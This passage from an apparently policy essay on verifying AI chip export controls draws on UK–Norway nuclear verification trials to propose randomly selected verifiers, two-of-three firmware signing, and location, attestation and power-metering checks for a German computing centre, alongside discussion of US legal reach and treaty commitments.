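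Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe how it worked. The two countries agreed on one design, and each built a prototype. A detector recorded gamma rays from the container, and a small computer compared them with the signature of the declared material. The computer then showed a green or a red light and deleted the data. In June 2009 they tested the prototypes in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, using a cobalt source in place of plutonium. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. The instrument gave the right answer all four times, and both teams said they were highly confident that they had met their obligations.

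That result is weaker than it looks. The host supplied the equipment and its staff operated it, but the inspectors skipped the hardest step, which was authenticating it, although the design allowed them to have any module swapped before use and to take the old one away for examination. The exercise also had simple practical failures, as some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

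A second exercise, at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, went worse for the inspectors, who this time came from Norway. Slides from the UK government (2012) show that the host again supplied and ran the equipment but agreed to random selection. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the host withheld the building's plans and details of how the containers were made. The inspectors left with incomplete information and could not work out whether the host could fake a measurement. American inspectors might have the same trouble in a German data centre if the operator told them nothing about its network.

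Random selection is the most useful idea to borrow. MacArthur and colleagues propose six steps:

1. Both sides design the instrument together.
2. The host checks several identical copies for leaks.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home.
4. The inspector takes the second copy apart in its own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the first copy together.
6. They use it.

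Suppose the host makes ten copies and rigs some of them. It succeeds only if the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one. The host's best plan is to rig five, which gives it this chance:

5/10 × 5/9 ≈ 28%

If the inspector takes home three copies instead of one, the host's best chance falls to about 13%. This assumes the inspector always recognises a rigged copy, which is more plausible for a simple instrument than for a GPU.

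MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the method moves the problem without solving it. The copy in use has to stay identical to the one in the laboratory, so somebody must guard it inside the host's building. They recommend modular instruments, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home.

Britain and Norway tested their instrument on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and on reference samples in 2014, then published the design, but the instrument never went into service. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK*, re-examined the data and found discrepancies in the instrument's analysis of radiation and too little attention to background radiation. *The disarmament laboratory* (2019) describes the instrument as a research tool and notes that New START, the last arms treaty between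 the United States and Russia, used only fairly crude detectors to confirm that no radiation source was present.

Other projects have done no better. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of work had not produced a single information barrier that both hosts and inspectors would accept. They blame distrust of the electronics. Their own prototype uses an Apple IIe computer, whose processor has only about 4,200 transistors and was designed in the 1970s, before anyone could have planned a back door for this instrument. The prototype can detect subtle differences in radiation within two or three minutes.

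This record is discouraging, but verifying AI chips is easier. The British and Norwegian inspectors could not tell whether the object in the first container was a real warhead, whereas an AI chip leaves the factory with a key that identifies it, though both sides then have to trust the factory. A mistake might also mean missing a few hundred smuggled chips rather than a hidden nuclear weapon. The verifier can be a simple computer that runs published code on an old, well-documented processor.

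The United States already has some experience of hosting monitoring equipment supplied by a foreign partner. In June 2022, it took part in a demonstration of one such device at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant. The device was an American design, which must have made it easier to accept.

### Two signatures out of three

A local verifier limits what the supplier learns but doesn't stop the supplier from changing the chip. To prevent that, the chip itself has to require more than one signature before it runs new firmware.

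Suppose each chip permanently stores three public keys, belonging to the supplier, the host state and a third party, and accepts an update only if at least two of these parties have signed it.

| Party | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Write updates, or stop writing them | Add an off switch or new reporting |
| Host state | Tell operators not to install an update | Remove the location check |
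| Third party | Publish a warning about an update | Change anything, or block an update that the other two support |

If Nvidia finds a serious flaw, it can write a fix and get either Germany or the third party to sign it. If Washington orders Nvidia to add a kill switch, Nvidia's signature alone isn't enough. If Nvidia goes bankrupt or Washington forbids it to help, Germany and the third party can sign a fix themselves. But they could write one only if they had the source code and the tools to build it, so Nvidia would have to deposit both with someone in advance.

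Each pair also creates a risk. Germany and the third party could agree to delete the location check, so Washington has to trust the third party. Nvidia and the third party could approve an update that Germany dislikes. Germany could tell its operators not to install it, but that wouldn't protect Germany if the chips need regular updates to keep working. A buyer should therefore insist that old firmware never expires.

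The rule also makes theft and delay less dangerous. Assume that each party has a 1% chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year. With one signature, that is also the chance that a thief can sign updates. With two out of three, it is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If each party is unable to sign 5% of the time, requiring all three signatures would delay updates 14% of the time, while requiring any two would delay them only 0.7% of the time. These figures assume that the parties fail independently, which they would not if one government could give orders to two of them. For that reason, an American company or a body certified by the Commerce Department would be a poor choice of third party for Germany, as a German institute would be for the United States.

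A non-profit body in another allied country might suit both governments. The University of Cambridge describes lowRISC, which maintains OpenTitan, as a "neutral home" for open chip designs. Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland, yet the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it, so both governments would want to vet the non-profit's staff and see its accounts.

Extra signatures would not reveal a well-hidden trigger in an update or remove a hidden function from the silicon.

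Chips already in use accept the supplier's signature alone, and owners can't change this because it is fixed in the hardware. For now, a data centre could run a simpler version on its own network, using an update server that distributes updates only after two parties approve them. This would keep out unwanted updates, but Germany and the third party still couldn't issue a fix without Nvidia. Allowing them to do so would require a new generation of chips.

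The same voting rule could apply to penalties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with mechanisms that enforce rules as well as check them, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### The reach of American law

Nvidia could also put its promises in a contract, but a contract can't authorise it to disobey American law. In the best-known attempt to compel a company's signature, a US magistrate judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped its request the next month after finding another way into the phone. In the meantime, a New York judge had sided with Apple in a similar case. The courts have therefore not settled whether the government can force a company to sign software. Nvidia would be in a weaker position than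 Apple because it needs export licences from the government it would be defying.

The dispute over the CLOUD Act concerns data. In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft fought the demand up to the Supreme Court, and Congress ended the case in March 2018 by passing the act. The act requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order.

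But under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court order does not by itself justify handing over personal data. The order must normally be based on an international agreement, and the EU, unlike Britain, has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The EU's Data Act adds some protection for other data held by cloud providers. An American company in Frankfurt could therefore receive an order that it can't obey without breaking European law. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened.

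The CLOUD Act may matter less for chip reports than Europeans fear, because Washington can already seek the reports through subpoenas and Commerce Department audits. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia is adding a vice president to oversee intelligence and national security work. Storing the reports on an Nvidia server in Frankfurt would therefore do little to protect a buyer. A verifier that Nvidia doesn't run, and that never sends Nvidia its detailed records, would protect the buyer much more.

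Microsoft has gone further than most suppliers in trying to bind itself. In April 2025 it promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it lost in court. Nvidia could make a similar promise about firmware, but it would have to deposit the code abroad before any dispute, with an export licence already in place, because the US government could forbid the transfer later.

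### What governments could promise

A treaty could limit what Washington asks of Nvidia. It might allow location checks, forbid off switches and require both governments to approve any new kind of report. But American presidents have left treaties, including the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. The notice period for withdrawal is therefore very important. COMCASA's is six months, but two years would give a ministry time to move its most sensitive work to other chips.

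Supply is harder to guarantee. The Pentagon has arrangements with more than a dozen countries to prioritise each other's defence orders, but they aren't binding. A licence exemption for data centres that pass their checks would be worth more. However, the Commerce Department could withdraw an exemption it had written, and it might do so before the public could comment, as happened when the November 2026 rule on remote access took effect. An exemption that Congress wrote into law would be considerably safer.

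Washington would give up less by offering equal treatment, and might persuade more allies. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and others feared that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, since countries with nuclear weapons would be exempt. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same international inspectors. The offer helped bring those allies into the non-proliferation treaty, even though the agreement did not take effect until 1980 and the inspectors have visited only a few of the plants.

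Neither Huizenga's amendment nor Nvidia's requirement covers American data centres. If a few large ones answered the same questions, through a verifier that allied inspectors had examined, each side would have a reason to limit the scope of the questions.

### A package for a European computing centre

Consider a public computing centre in Germany with 5,000 chips similar to the H100, which universities and small companies use for research. Washington wants to know that the chips are still there. Germany wants to keep its researchers' work private and the machines running. The two governments and Nvidia might agree on these terms:

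- A German agency runs the verifier, on hardware that both sides designed and the United States picked at random from several copies.
- Two of three parties must approve changes to the verifier's software and to the chips' firmware.
- Nvidia deposits its firmware source code and build tools with the third party, which releases them if security fixes stop for 90 days.
- A failed check leads to a joint visit within two weeks, and nobody may slow or stop the chips.
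- Either government must give two years' notice to leave, and a comparable American centre answers the same questions.

For location, the verifier would ping every chip once a week. The obvious question is whether all 5,000 replied, but it would be useless. If each chip innocently misses 1% of its checks, about 50 will be silent in a typical week, and the answer will practically always be no. A better question is whether any chip has missed three checks in a row. The expected number of false alarms is:

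5,000 × 0.01³ = 0.005 a week

That is about one every four years, if the misses are independent. In practice, a broken chip sends no signal, so staff would have to log broken and stored chips and show them to inspectors. A thief would have a head start of about three weeks. Once a year, American and German inspectors could also check for 60 chips chosen at random. If 5% of the chips were missing, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). All of this could begin on recent chips after a firmware update.

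Attestation would use the same verifier. Each week it would compare every chip's firmware with the approved list, and Washington would learn only whether all the chips that replied had passed. The list of machines without the latest security update would stay in Germany. The verifier would also keep its own copies of the chips' certificates, and revoking one would take two signatures, so Nvidia could not lock the centre's users out by itself. Users could also ask the verifier for proof that nobody had altered the machines running their work.

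Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for checks between hostile states, where the owner may attack its own chips. Tampering is less of a worry at a German public centre, because the staff would have to hide it from their own government.

Metering would be the hardest part, since no current chip has a secure meter. The centre could use its job records instead and check them against power meters on the racks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sensors of this kind because operators can add them to existing machines, and one per rack is enough if both sides tolerate larger errors. Suppose the agreed question is whether any project used more than 10²⁵ operations in a quarter without telling the authorities. At 40% of its maximum rate, the whole centre would do this much work in a quarter:

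5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

A 10% gap between the power readings and the job records would leave about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained, roughly a sixth of the limit. A fairly crude meter could therefore catch a hidden training run of that size. Washington would never see the total or the project names.

The two governments would first need a reason to ask. The Chip Security Act is about diversion, which a location check would address much more directly than a meter would. No agreement between the United States and Germany limits how much computing a research project may use, and until one does, the centre would gain almost nothing from a meter that reports to outsiders.
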